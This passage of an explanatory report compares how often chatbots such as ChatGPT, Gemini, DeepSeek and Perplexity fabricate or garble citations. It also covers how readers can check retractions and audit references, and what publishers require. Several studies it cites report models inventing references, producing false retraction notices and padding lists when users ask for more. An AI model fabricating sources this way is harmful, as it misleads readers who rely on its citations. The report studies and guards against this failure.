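score = 1 − (retracted works used as support without warning) / (all citations used as support)

The score doesn't penalise a system for discussing a retracted paper as history, which is sensible. But a report with 40 supporting citations, one of them retracted, would score 0.975 even if its main recommendation rested on the retracted paper. According to the paper, high scores are normal because retractions are rare, and the score is most informative on contested topics. For a single answer, noting which claim depends on the retracted work is more useful than the score.

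### Looking up a retraction

Chatbots are unreliable at identifying retracted papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's sound ones. These figures imply that at least a quarter of their warnings about Boldt's papers were false.

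Models without web access miss even more retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three openly available models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models described 82 to 88 percent of the papers as not retracted, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did worst. They often explained that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they were checking the supplied text instead of recalling news of the retraction.

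About one in 1,000 answers in this test was a false alarm. Boldt's reputation may explain the much higher rate in Metze's test, because a model that associates the name with retractions may also label Boldt's sound papers as retracted. The models in Thelwall's test also generated detailed but false retraction notices for sound papers, so a specific reason for a retraction doesn't prove that the paper was retracted.

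Looking up whether a paper has been retracted takes about a minute. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a 2021 paper on tamoxifen and breast cancer that its journal retracted on 12 May 2025. The librarians had found it through the Retraction Watch Database, and both the publisher's page and PubMed clearly marked it as retracted. A checker should search by DOI and read the current record, because a saved PDF or a copy on another site may predate the retraction notice.

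The notice is worth reading because a correction may concern only a misspelt name, or it may change the number the chatbot cited. An expression of concern means the journal has doubts about the paper but hasn't reached a decision. If the journal has retracted the paper, the chatbot's claim may still be true, but it needs another source that doesn't rely on the retracted data. A systematic review published before the retraction may include those data, so the checker should look for the retracted paper in the review's list of studies.

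## How search, reasoning models and DeepSeek compare

Some tools give far fewer bad references than others, so the choice of tool affects how much checking is needed. Published comparisons offer fairly good reasons to turn on web search but much weaker evidence about reasoning models, and their results for DeepSeek conflict.

### ChatGPT and Gemini with and without search

Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, tested six chatbot versions: ChatGPT-4.0, ChatGPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro without web search, and ChatGPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with it. They took 25 topics from well-cited ear, nose and throat papers with "guideline" in the title. They asked each version for references on guidelines for each topic, and repeated this on three consecutive days, always in a new conversation.

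The researchers looked up the chatbots' 1,947 references in PubMed, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They counted a reference as accurate if all its details were right, even if it had no DOI. ChatGPT-4.1 with search had the highest share of accurate references, at 51 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, at 41 percent.

The researchers took each topic from a guideline paper, its core reference. ChatGPT-4.1 with search cited that paper with correct details in 58.7 percent of its answers (44 of 75). This was the easier task, because the question nearly repeated the paper's title. The 51 percent figure covers every reference the chatbot listed, so it is the better guide to a whole bibliography.

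DOI errors were common, especially from ChatGPT. Often only the last digit was wrong, but the DOI then led to a different paper. Some author lists included extra names, which seemed to come from other works on the same page. If so, the chatbot was copying from the wrong entry on a real page, which search does not prevent. Other references listed the right authors in the wrong order or named an organisation instead of the authors. Entirely false references made up 1 to 22 percent of ChatGPT's lists and 0 to 26 percent of Gemini's, depending on the version and the day.

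The test may understate how useful search is to people who follow links, because the researchers asked only for bibliographic data and ignored any links the chatbots added.

The abstract also links more highly cited topics to fewer errors, but in the detailed results this link was statistically significant only for ChatGPT-4.0. A highly cited topic therefore does not guarantee good references from a newer version.

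In a much larger test, turning on web search and telling the model to reason step by step did not consistently lower the share of invalid references. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science, and checked the titles of 331,809 references. They always turned the two settings on or off together, so the test can't separate their effects.

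The two studies may disagree because the researchers asked for different things. Pastucha and colleagues asked about narrow topics, for which one good search can find the main guideline. Xu and colleagues asked for up to 30 references on a whole field, such as computer vision. A few search results can't fill a list that long, so the models may have written the rest from memory.

### What happened when librarians asked for more

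*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues) was published in October 2026, but the chat tools' answers date from August and September 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The librarians used a mixture of versions, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5, and often didn't record which one.

Thirteen health sciences librarians tested six tools between them. They asked for articles on "teach-back", in which patients explain their instructions in their own words, and on low-bacteria diets for patients at risk of infection. After the first answer, they asked up to three more times for "additional" articles. They counted a citation as real if it mostly matched an existing source, even if the year or volume was wrong.

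| Tool | Invented, counting every citation | Invented, counting each work once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 125 of 177 (71%) | 125 of 154 (81%) |
| Gemini | 97 of 153 (63%) | 63 of 88 (72%) |
| Copilot | 84 of 202 (42%) | 72 of 99 (73%) |
| Claude | 37 of 138 (27%) | 31 of 78 (40%) |
| Perplexity | 10 of 334 (3%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| OpenEvidence | None | None |

The second column is higher because the tools repeated real articles much more often than invented ones, so most of the duplicates removed were real articles. The first column is closer to what one person would see in an answer, while the second describes a list that merges many people's answers.

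Perplexity and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, both build their answers from searches. Copilot could also search, but it still invented citations on the teach-back request. Its first answers contained 30 real citations and no invented ones. When the librarians asked for more, the next three rounds contained 46 real citations and 44 invented ones. Gemini's invented citations rose from 3 of 19 in the first round to 20 of 29 in the last. The tools probably ran out of articles they could easily find but kept producing references because the user had asked for them. ChatGPT and Claude didn't follow this pattern. ChatGPT invented 20 of its first 23 citations, and Claude's results changed little from round to round.

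For comparison, the librarians ran simple PubMed searches on the same topics. The teach-back search found 36 records, all real. Across both topics, a reader had to look at 3.26 PubMed results on average to find one relevant article, compared with 1.09 results from Perplexity. Perplexity was therefore a quick way to find a few articles. PubMed was better for a thorough search because it returned a longer list and another person could repeat the search exactly.

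### Asking the same question again

Chatbots often give different references when someone repeats a question. In Pastucha and colleagues' test, each version of ChatGPT gave the core paper on all three days for at most 20 percent of topics, and each version of Gemini did so for at most 16 percent. Agreement between days was low (kappa 0.01 to 0.32).

A short calculation shows how little one day's success helped to predict the next. If ChatGPT-4.1 with search had a 58.7 percent chance of giving the core paper each day, regardless of the topic or what it had done before, it would succeed on all three days for

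0.587³ ≈ 0.20

or 20 percent of topics. That already equals the best result for any ChatGPT version. Someone who gets the right paper on Monday therefore can't assume that a colleague who asks the same question on Tuesday will get it too.

Ettien and colleagues measured agreement between people instead of days:

consistency = 100 × (number of times a librarian saw a real work) / (number of real works × number of librarians)

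Each librarian counts at most once for each work. If five librarians each saw six real works, and 20 different ones between them, the score would be 100 × 30/(20 × 5), or 30. That is close to the minimum for five people, which is 20 if no two of them see the same work. The minimum depends on the size of the group, so scores from groups of different sizes are hard to compare. Even so, most of the tools showed very little consistency, while a PubMed search would score 100.

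Repeating a question can still help a checker, because real references recur more often than invented ones. Xu and colleagues scored references on how consistently they reappeared across runs. The average reached 0.58 for DeepSeek's valid references, but no model's invented references averaged more than 0.23. The librarians also rarely saw an invented citation twice. A reference that appears in several new conversations is therefore more likely to be real, though the checker still needs to look it up. Appearing only once is weaker evidence that a reference is invented, because the references that recurred most were to very well-known papers, and a real but obscure paper may appear only once.

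### Five tests of DeepSeek

Anyone looking for DeepSeek's error rate will find several, from tests that had little in common.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3*, gave both models questions from patients, scan reports and difficult cases. The scans were PET/CT, a type often used in cancer care. Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025), in *AI in conjunctivitis research*, asked DeepSeek and ChatGPT once for 30 references on an eye infection. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista posed as a student and asked the free versions of eight chatbots for ten references in each of five fields.

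In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) asked both models for a diagnosis, an explanation and relevant literature. They ran the models inside Perplexity, using a version of R1 that Perplexity had modified to remove censorship. The fifth test is by Xu and colleagues.

| Test | DeepSeek version and date | Web search | Sample | What counted as an error | Result |
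|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | R1, February 2025 | Not stated | 27 tasks with references | Any reference that was outdated, generic, wrongly cited or impossible to find | R1 fully valid in 10 tasks, GPT-5.3 in 9 |
| Hasnain and colleagues | Not stated; published August 2025 | Not stated | 30 references from DeepSeek, 15 from ChatGPT | A fake reference, judged by title | DeepSeek 7%, ChatGPT 13% |
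| Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista | V3, February 2025 | Not stated | 50 references from each chatbot | A fabricated work, or a mistake in any of five details | DeepSeek: none fabricated, 48% fully correct |
| Bajwa and colleagues | R1, March 2025 | Through Perplexity, a search product | 162 medical cases | An invented citation, looked for in wrong answers | None seen for R1 or Gemini 3 Pro |
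| Xu and colleagues | V3.1, released August 2025 | On in some runs | 27,973 references | No sufficiently similar title found | DeepSeek 14.2%, GPT-5 50.9% |

The PET/CT result is no evidence of a difference between the models, because they were only one task apart. Each task was scored as a whole, so one weak reference was enough to keep it from being fully valid. In 12 of R1's 27 tasks, the problem was an outdated address or a generic reference. The researchers' example of a generic reference is the eighth edition of the *AJCC Cancer Staging Manual*, a real book that a checker can find.

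R1 gave an invented reference in three tasks and GPT-5.3 in two. R1's rate of 11.1 percent is therefore the share of tasks with an invented reference. If each task had five references, three invented ones would be only about 2 percent of the total.

In the conjunctivitis test, ChatGPT and DeepSeek each gave two fake references. The percentages differ only because ChatGPT's list was half as long. If both chatbots invented references at the same rate, at least two of the four fakes would be in ChatGPT's list about 41 percent of the time, so the gap could easily be chance. DeepSeek's count is also uncertain. The paper's table lists two fakes, but according to its text, all 30 titles were correct and some were duplicates. DeepSeek gave only titles, while ChatGPT also gave authors, volumes and issue numbers, some of them wrong.

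DeepSeek fabricated none of its 50 references in the student test, probably in large part because 84 percent of them were books. Across all eight chatbots, 12.9 percent of book references were wrong or fabricated, compared with 78 percent of references to journal articles. A student who needed recent articles might have had much worse results. Even for the same kind of request, DeepSeek's true fabrication rate could be nearly 6 percent, because a sample of 50 references is too small to rule that out.

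Bajwa and colleagues conclude that the references in their test generally came from real sources. Their error analysis only weakly supports this, because they applied it only to wrong answers. On the open-ended questions, they analyzed 31 of R1's 162 answers and 18 of Gemini's. They also gave each wrong answer only one error label, so an answer with both circular reasoning and an invented citation could be counted only as circular reasoning.

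The counts of unrelated references are inconsistent too. R1 averaged 18.7 references per case in the abstract, of which 5.2 (28 percent) were unrelated, but 33.1 in the results table, of which 3.1 (9 percent) were unrelated. Gemini's figures are the same in both places and come to 8 percent, so R1 looks much worse than Gemini in the abstract and almost the same in the table.

### Why these rates cannot be pooled

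The small tests of DeepSeek can't be meaningfully combined into one rate, because they mix tasks with references, R1 with V3, and specialist articles with textbooks. Adding three PET/CT tasks with an invented reference, two fake conjunctivitis references and no fabricated student references gives 5 failures out of 107, or about 5 percent. That is lower than the 33.6 percent fabrication rate that Topaz and colleagues found for R1 without search, and lower than the 10 to 58 percent per answer for DeepSeek-V3.2 in the rosacea study.

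Results can differ greatly even for the same model version. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) also tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and could not verify 2,448 of its 8,471 references (28.9 percent), twice the rate in *GhostCite*. The studies used different prompts and different rules for matching references to real works.

The rankings also differ between studies. In *GhostCite*, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate of all 13 models, far below GPT-5. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, it came third, behind GPT-5-mini at 11.4 percent and GPT-5-nano at 23.3 percent. These two models are smaller relatives of GPT-5, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but neither DeepSeek nor the GPT-5 family ranks higher in both studies. The two smaller models also gave far fewer references than the others for the same prompts, which may have helped them avoid doubtful ones.

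Perplexity, a search tool, varied just as much between tests. In the librarians' test, 3 percent of its citations were invented. Five months later, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista classed 72 percent of its references as wrong or fabricated. The tool may have changed in between, but the requests also differed. The librarians asked for articles on one hospital practice, while Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista asked for ten references on a whole field, such as cardiology or sociology.

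A fair comparison would give every tool the same questions in the same week, with the same search setting, and score each reference by the same rules. A rate from any one of these tests is useful mainly to someone making a similar request to the same version of the tool.

### Does reasoning itself help?

A reasoning model might give better references because it can plan its searches, detect details that don't fit together, or decline to answer. But longer reasoning can also give it more chances to justify a plausible guess. Testing the effect of reasoning requires running the same model on the same questions, with the same search setting, with and without reasoning. None of the following comparisons does that.

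The best-known comparison uses REASONS, a benchmark in which a model reads a sentence from a scientific paper and has to supply the citation. *Popular AIs head-to-head* (Gaur, 2025), which Route Fifty also published, compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1 on about 4,100 papers. R1's hallucination rate was nearly 85 percent and o1's was about 35 percent. Gaur notes that R1 tried to answer every item, which raised its rate. Both are reasoning models, so this comparison can't show whether reasoning helps.

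A later version of the benchmark paper *REASONS* (Tilwani, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) added o1, R1 and GPT-4o. In a sample that people checked, OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, had a hallucination rate of 18.0 percent, about the same as the 17.6 percent for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, had a rate of 71.3 percent. The scoring required an exact match and allowed models to decline to answer, so R1's rate may be high partly because it got small details wrong and rarely declined.

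Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* bases the claim in its title on tests from early 2025. The tests measured hallucination in general, not in citations. R1 and V3 were also trained differently, so the reasoning R1 does when it answers may not be the cause of the difference.

Bajwa and colleagues found that wrong diagnoses usually came with longer reasoning. In one case, R1 took 56 steps, some of them contradictory, to reach the wrong answer. R1 also averaged more steps than Gemini 3 Pro and was less accurate. But hard cases may cause both long reasoning and wrong answers, so this doesn't show that shorter reasoning would have helped. Still, the length of an explanation is no reason to trust its references.

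Search and reasoning together don't make a model a good judge of references either. Xu and colleagues enabled both in 13 models, gave them 100 references, half of them valid, and asked whether each one was valid. The models were right 38 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 35 percent of the time, while random guessing would score 50 percent. Scores this far below chance are odd. Unusable replies may have contributed, and the models may not have searched.

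One comparison tested the effect of search alone on R1, but it measured the accuracy of answers, not references. The review *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* reports that R1 scored 77.1 percent on gastroenterology board examinations without search and 81.5 percent with it. This gain may not carry over to citations, because a chatbot can choose the right answer and still cite the wrong paper.

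DeepSeek's switch for written-out reasoning now makes a proper test of its effect fairly easy. A researcher could put the same questions to one model with the switch on and off, first without search and then with it. Detecting a fall in the fabrication rate from 30 to 20 percent would take about 290 references in each setting, at the usual 80 percent power and 5 percent significance. The number needed would be higher in practice, because bad references tend to cluster in the same answers. Most of the DeepSeek tests above are far too small to detect a difference of this size.

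### Errors to expect from different requests

The subject of a request can affect the rate of invalid references more than the choice between two good models. In *GhostCite*, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 2.6 percent for computer vision and 52.5 percent for a miscellaneous category of computer science. All the models did poorly in some fields. Their average rate was 80.2 percent for digital libraries, compared with 28.8 percent for research on language processing.

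The share of invalid references rose steadily with their stated publication year, from 27.6 percent for 2000 to 98.8 percent for 2025. Most of the models' training data probably included few papers from 2025. Someone who asks for "the latest studies" without search is therefore asking for the references that a model is least able to reproduce from its training. These figures combine runs with and without search, so they can't show how much a well-used search tool would help.

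Textbook citations tend to contain a different kind of error. The book usually exists, but Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista often found details from several editions in one reference, such as one edition's year and another's authors. The reader can find the book easily but may open an edition with different page numbers or advice. Old works are also common in chatbots' reference lists, and a classic textbook may be a poor source for a question about current treatment.

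Some invented references might look believable in a single answer but are easy to spot when a user compares answers on different subjects. In the same study, Copilot gave essentially the same ten references for all five fields. For example, "Green and Brown (2013)" appeared with volume 27, issue 4 and pages 201–215 each time, while the subject of its title changed from mechanical design to French painting.

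Given these patterns, the safest way to start is with search on and a narrow request, such as "Find the current guideline on sudden hearing loss." A request like "Give me 30 references on hearing" makes the tool more likely to pad the list. If the first answer contains only four good references, PubMed or a library catalogue is a better place to find a fifth than asking the chatbot for more.

### Systems in use in late 2026

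These tests mostly cover models from 2024 and 2025. They don't include GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 4 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so their rates shouldn't be used for those systems.

Evidence on somewhat older 2026 systems is encouraging but narrow. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 did well in Hell and colleagues' test, but that result came from a single physics project. The OpenBioRQ results for DeepSeek-V4 mainly concern whether sources supported its claims, so they can't show whether V4 fabricates less than V3.1 or R1.

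A recent release date doesn't guarantee a low rate. *GhostCite* reports a rate of 80.0 percent for Grok-4-Fast, released in September 2025, and 21.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, released four months earlier. These models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't show that models get worse over time, only that release date is a poor way to choose between them.

Someone who relies on a new system can run a small trial on their own subject:

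1. Write three narrow questions of the kind the tool will have to answer.
2. Ask each one in a fresh conversation on three different days, with the settings intended for normal use.
3. Look up every reference, and count fabricated works separately from metadata errors.
4. Repeat the trial after a change of model or search setting.

The trial can reveal a bad tool quickly, but it can't prove that a tool is safe. If none of n references is fabricated, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 3/n, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. After 30 references with none fabricated, the rate could therefore still be almost 10 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300 references with none fabricated.

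## Deciding how much to check

A trial can measure how often a tool makes mistakes on a subject, but someone still has to check a particular answer to find which of its references are wrong. Few people have time to check everything, so the amount of checking should depend on what happens if a claim is wrong and on who else will rely on it. For example, a bad source matters much more to a pharmacist working out a dose than to someone who wants to know when a bridge opened.

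### Checks for three kinds of use

The levels in this table are suggestions, not an official standard.

| | Private question | Published paper or report | Clinical or legal decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist as described? | Only for claims the user will act on | Every reference | Every reference |
| Does the link open? | Only for claims the user will act on | Every link | Every link, with a saved copy of the page |
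| Does the source support the claim? | Only for claims the user will act on | Every claim behind a conclusion, and a random sample of the rest | Every claim, against the full text |
| What kind of evidence is it? | A glance at the site and date | Every source behind a conclusion, with a retraction lookup for every article | Every source, including whether it is still current |
| Did the model use the source? | Skip | Only to trace an error | Only to trace an error |
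| Who signs off? | The user | A named author | The clinician or lawyer responsible |
| What is recorded? | Nothing, or the link and date | The saved answer, and a grade for each pair checked | The same, with the supporting passages and the date of sign-off |

For a private question, it is usually enough to open the link behind the one sentence that matters and find the passage that supports it. A claim that the user then repeats in a work email or a school essay needs the checks in the next column.

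Readers of a published paper will assume that its author has seen every source. The author should therefore look up every reference and read at least enough of each work to know that it is relevant. Comparing the wording of a claim with its source is slower, so the author can do this for only a sample of the background claims, such as a statement that asthma is common, but should do it for every other claim, including the figure in the abstract. The record should show which claims the author closely compared with their sources, so that a co-author doesn't assume that somebody checked them all.

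Every citation behind a clinical or legal decision should be checked, not just a sample. The chatbot's answer is useful as a list of places to look, but the decision should rest on the guideline, trial or judgment itself. A lawyer has to read the cited page of the judgment, because confirming that the case exists won't reveal a wrong page number, and then find out whether a later court has overruled it. The person who would have to answer for the decision should be the one who signs. For a drug dose, a second person should read the source without seeing the first person's grade, since graders who see an earlier verdict tend to agree with it.

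### An audit of a 40-citation report

Suppose a deep research agent has written a report for a town council on lowering the speed limit to 20 miles per hour. For simplicity, the report has 40 claim-citation pairs, each with a different source. Published rates give the auditor a rough idea of what to expect.

| Fault | Published rate | Expected among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Link does not resolve, OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 4 |
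| Link does not resolve, Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 7 |
| Source gives no support, OpenBioRQ, stricter judge | 15.9% | 6 |
| Source gives no support, OpenBioRQ, more lenient judge | 10.6% | 4 |
| Source does not fully support the claim, PwC study, proprietary models | 23–61% | 9–24 |

These are starting guesses. The link rates come from the agents' answers in spring 2025, and the support rates come from other models working on other subjects, and use different rules for partial support. Even if 15.9 percent were right for this agent, chance alone could easily produce between 2 and 11 unsupported citations in a list of 40. Unsupported claims also tend to cluster in some answers, which widens the range. The rows shouldn't be added together, because one citation can have several faults.

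The auditor looks up all 40 references and finds that 33 match their records, four have metadata errors, two are too vague to identify, and one matches no work. Four links don't open, though a title search finds two of those pages at new addresses.

Next, the auditor marks the five claims on which the council's decision depends, including the predicted fall in serious injuries, and reads the source for each. The source for that prediction reports a fall in collisions of all kinds but never mentions serious injuries, so the most important number in the report has no support. The auditor then reads the sources for nine more claims that look risky, for reasons explained below, and finds two more failures.

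That leaves 26 background claims. The auditor numbers them, draws ten at random and finds one unsupported. This suggests a rate of about 10 percent, but with so small a sample, up to seven of the other 16 could also be unsupported (at 95 percent confidence). The auditor can check those 16, delete the ones the report doesn't need, or tell the council that nobody has checked them.

### What a clean sample can and can't show

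If the sample had contained no failures, the auditor might have been tempted to approve the rest. The chance of drawing a clean sample from a faulty list is easy to calculate. If a share p of citations is unsupported and the auditor checks n of them at random, then

chance of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes a long list. In a list of 40, each check leaves fewer citations to draw from, so for larger samples a clean result is slightly less likely than the formula gives.

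| Random checks | Long list, 15.9% unsupported | List of 40, exactly 6 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 42% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 20 | 3% | 1% |

Somebody who checks five citations therefore has a good chance of missing the problem. The citations also have to be chosen at random rather than taken from the top of the list, because in Chen and colleagues' test of computer science references, the earliest ones were the most accurate.

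The 3/n limit for trials of a new tool, known as the rule of three, comes from the same formula. Setting the chance of finding no errors in n checks to 5 percent gives (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 clean checks, the exact limit is 9.5 percent, which is much higher than most people expect.

If 30 randomly chosen citations in the 40-citation report are all supported, ten remain unchecked, and two of those could still be unsupported. When two of the 40 citations are bad, 30 random checks miss both about 6 percent of the time.

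A low average error rate also doesn't help if one of those two citations supports the predicted fall in injuries. A sample can be used to estimate how common errors are in the list, but it can't show whether a particular unread source says what the report claims. Reading that source does show this, and it takes less time than drawing a sample, which is why the auditor started with the five decisive claims.

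### References to check first

Citations on obscure topics deserve early attention. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in June 2025 for six literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders. One review of each disorder was general and the other covered digital treatments such as apps. The disorders differ in how widely they have been studied. The researchers don't state whether web search was on.

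The researchers searched for all 176 references in Google Scholar, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat. Before calling a reference fabricated, they also looked through the journal issue it named.

| Topic | References | Fabricated | Real, with errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
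| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) |
| Total | 176 | 35 (20%) | 64 (36%) | 77 (44%) |

Depression, by far the most studied of the three disorders, had the fewest fabrications. Narrowing the question had no consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, 46 percent of references in the digital review were fabricated, compared with 17 percent in the general review. For body dysmorphic disorder, the general review had the higher rate, 32 percent compared with 24 percent.

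The difference between topics is less certain than the paper's statistical tests suggest, because they treat each reference as independent. GPT-4o wrote only two reviews per disorder, and one bad review can contain many bad references. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which tested citations on intensive care for brain injuries and similar conditions, also found differences among ten topics and describes them as "hypothesis-generating". Both results fit the explanation that models memorize much-cited papers best, so it is reasonable to check obscure references early, even though the exact rates won't carry over.

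Linardon and colleagues also found that 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to fabricated references led to real but unrelated articles. A checker who clicked the links without reading the titles would have accepted most of these references.

Exact numbers are worth checking next because they are easy to find in a source and easy to get wrong, and readers tend to repeat them. The mistake may also be in the source itself. Linardon and colleagues' abstract states that 20 of the 34 real references on body dysmorphic disorder were accurate, while their table gives 10 of 34. Their discussion also swaps two totals, giving 77 as the number of real references with errors when it is the number without. A chatbot could copy either statement exactly and still be wrong, and a checker would notice only by reading the table.

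A surprising claim is more likely than an ordinary one to be a mistake. Suppose that one citation in ten misstates its source, and that a well-informed reader would be surprised by half of the misstatements but only one in 20 of the accurate claims. Among 1,000 claims, 95 would then be surprising, and 50 of those would be wrong. That is more than half, compared with about 6 percent of the other claims. These proportions are invented, but the pattern holds whenever errors surprise people more often than facts do. Surprise is only a useful signal if the reader knows the subject, and it doesn't help find errors in important claims that seem ordinary.

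Some warning signs are visible in the reference itself. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that fabricated references list an average of 1.81 authors, fewer than real ones. A program trained only on features like this, without looking anything up, ranked a fabricated reference as more suspicious than a real one about 83 percent of the time, even for models it had not seen in training. Accuracy also rose from 16.5 to 95.6 percent when three or more models gave the same citation. Asking two more chatbots the same question can therefore help to sort a long list, but famous papers will pass this test most easily, and passing shows only that a work probably exists.

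References chosen because they look risky should be counted separately from those chosen at random. In the council report, two of the nine risky claims failed, but this doesn't show that 22 percent of the whole report is unsupported.

### What reviewers and editors miss

An author might hope that peer review will catch whatever is left. Two large audits from May 2026 suggest that it often doesn't.

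*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. A program searched for each reference's title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1 percent of them. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, and the program searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

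Some titles still had no match, but that had also been true before chatbots existed, because of typing errors and gaps in the indexes. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't label individual references. They estimated the excess over the earlier level, which in simplified form is

hallucinated references = all references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before chatbots)

By August 2025, when the data end, the excess had reached 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The researchers estimate 146,932 hallucinated references across the four collections in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to December.

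Zhao and colleagues call this figure conservative. They counted only nonexistent titles, not real titles with invented authors. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so they would miss an invented work that authors had copied from one another. But their method would also count references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. The link with AI use is indirect but fairly strong, since the rates were higher in papers and fields whose writing showed more signs of it.

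The invented references were spread across many papers, with only a few in each. The share of papers with a few unmatched references grew much faster than the share with at least half unmatched. If one reference in a list of 50 is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has only a 10 percent chance of picking it.

An estimated 78.8 percent of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained in the journal versions. That percentage may be somewhat high if it includes real works that the program failed to match, because editors would have had no reason to remove them.

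The other audit is a letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz, who also led the test of 26 models, and colleagues. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their program compared each reference in PubMed Central's open-access collection with the record behind its identifier. If the two didn't match, it searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. (Retraction Watch's report of the letter misprints the total as 4,406.)

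| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

About 91 percent of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references. In the worst case, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, all tailored to a narrow topic in urinary surgery and credited to real urologists. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*.

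The program's precision was 91 percent, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references that it flagged may be real. According to Practical Neurology, the validation did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the program caught, so the number it missed is unknown. The true total is probably much higher. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years.

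Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* program couldn't check every reference. It covered only the open-access part of the archive, and HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) reports that it skipped the 23 percent of references without a PMID. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) points out that few journals ask authors for PMIDs, so publishers or the archive probably add most of them by matching titles. An invented work would often not get a PMID, so the program would skip it. The *Lancet* figure is better read as a minimum that includes some false alarms, and Zhao and colleagues' figure as an estimate that depends on the earlier baseline.

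Neither audit checked whether real sources support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues expect mismatches between claims and sources to be more common than invented titles and harder to detect.

### What publishers now require

Publishers mostly make authors responsible for checking. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes people responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI and for citing appropriate sources. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* requires authors to disclose how they used AI and bars them from citing AI output as a primary source. A journal may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances.

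The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and other medical journals, went further in August. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), authors may not use AI to generate or format references and should use ordinary reference software instead. They may use AI to search the literature if they disclose this and verify the results. Authors can therefore find a paper through a chatbot but must take the reference from the paper's own record, which is also the safest method for anyone else. The disclosure must give the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where the author used it. Authors remain responsible for accuracy whether or not they used AI, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

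JMIR Publications, which published the Linardon study, requires authors to check any reference AI suggests and make sure it is relevant. Its editors may ask for the prompts and responses, so an author who didn't save the conversation may be unable to comply.

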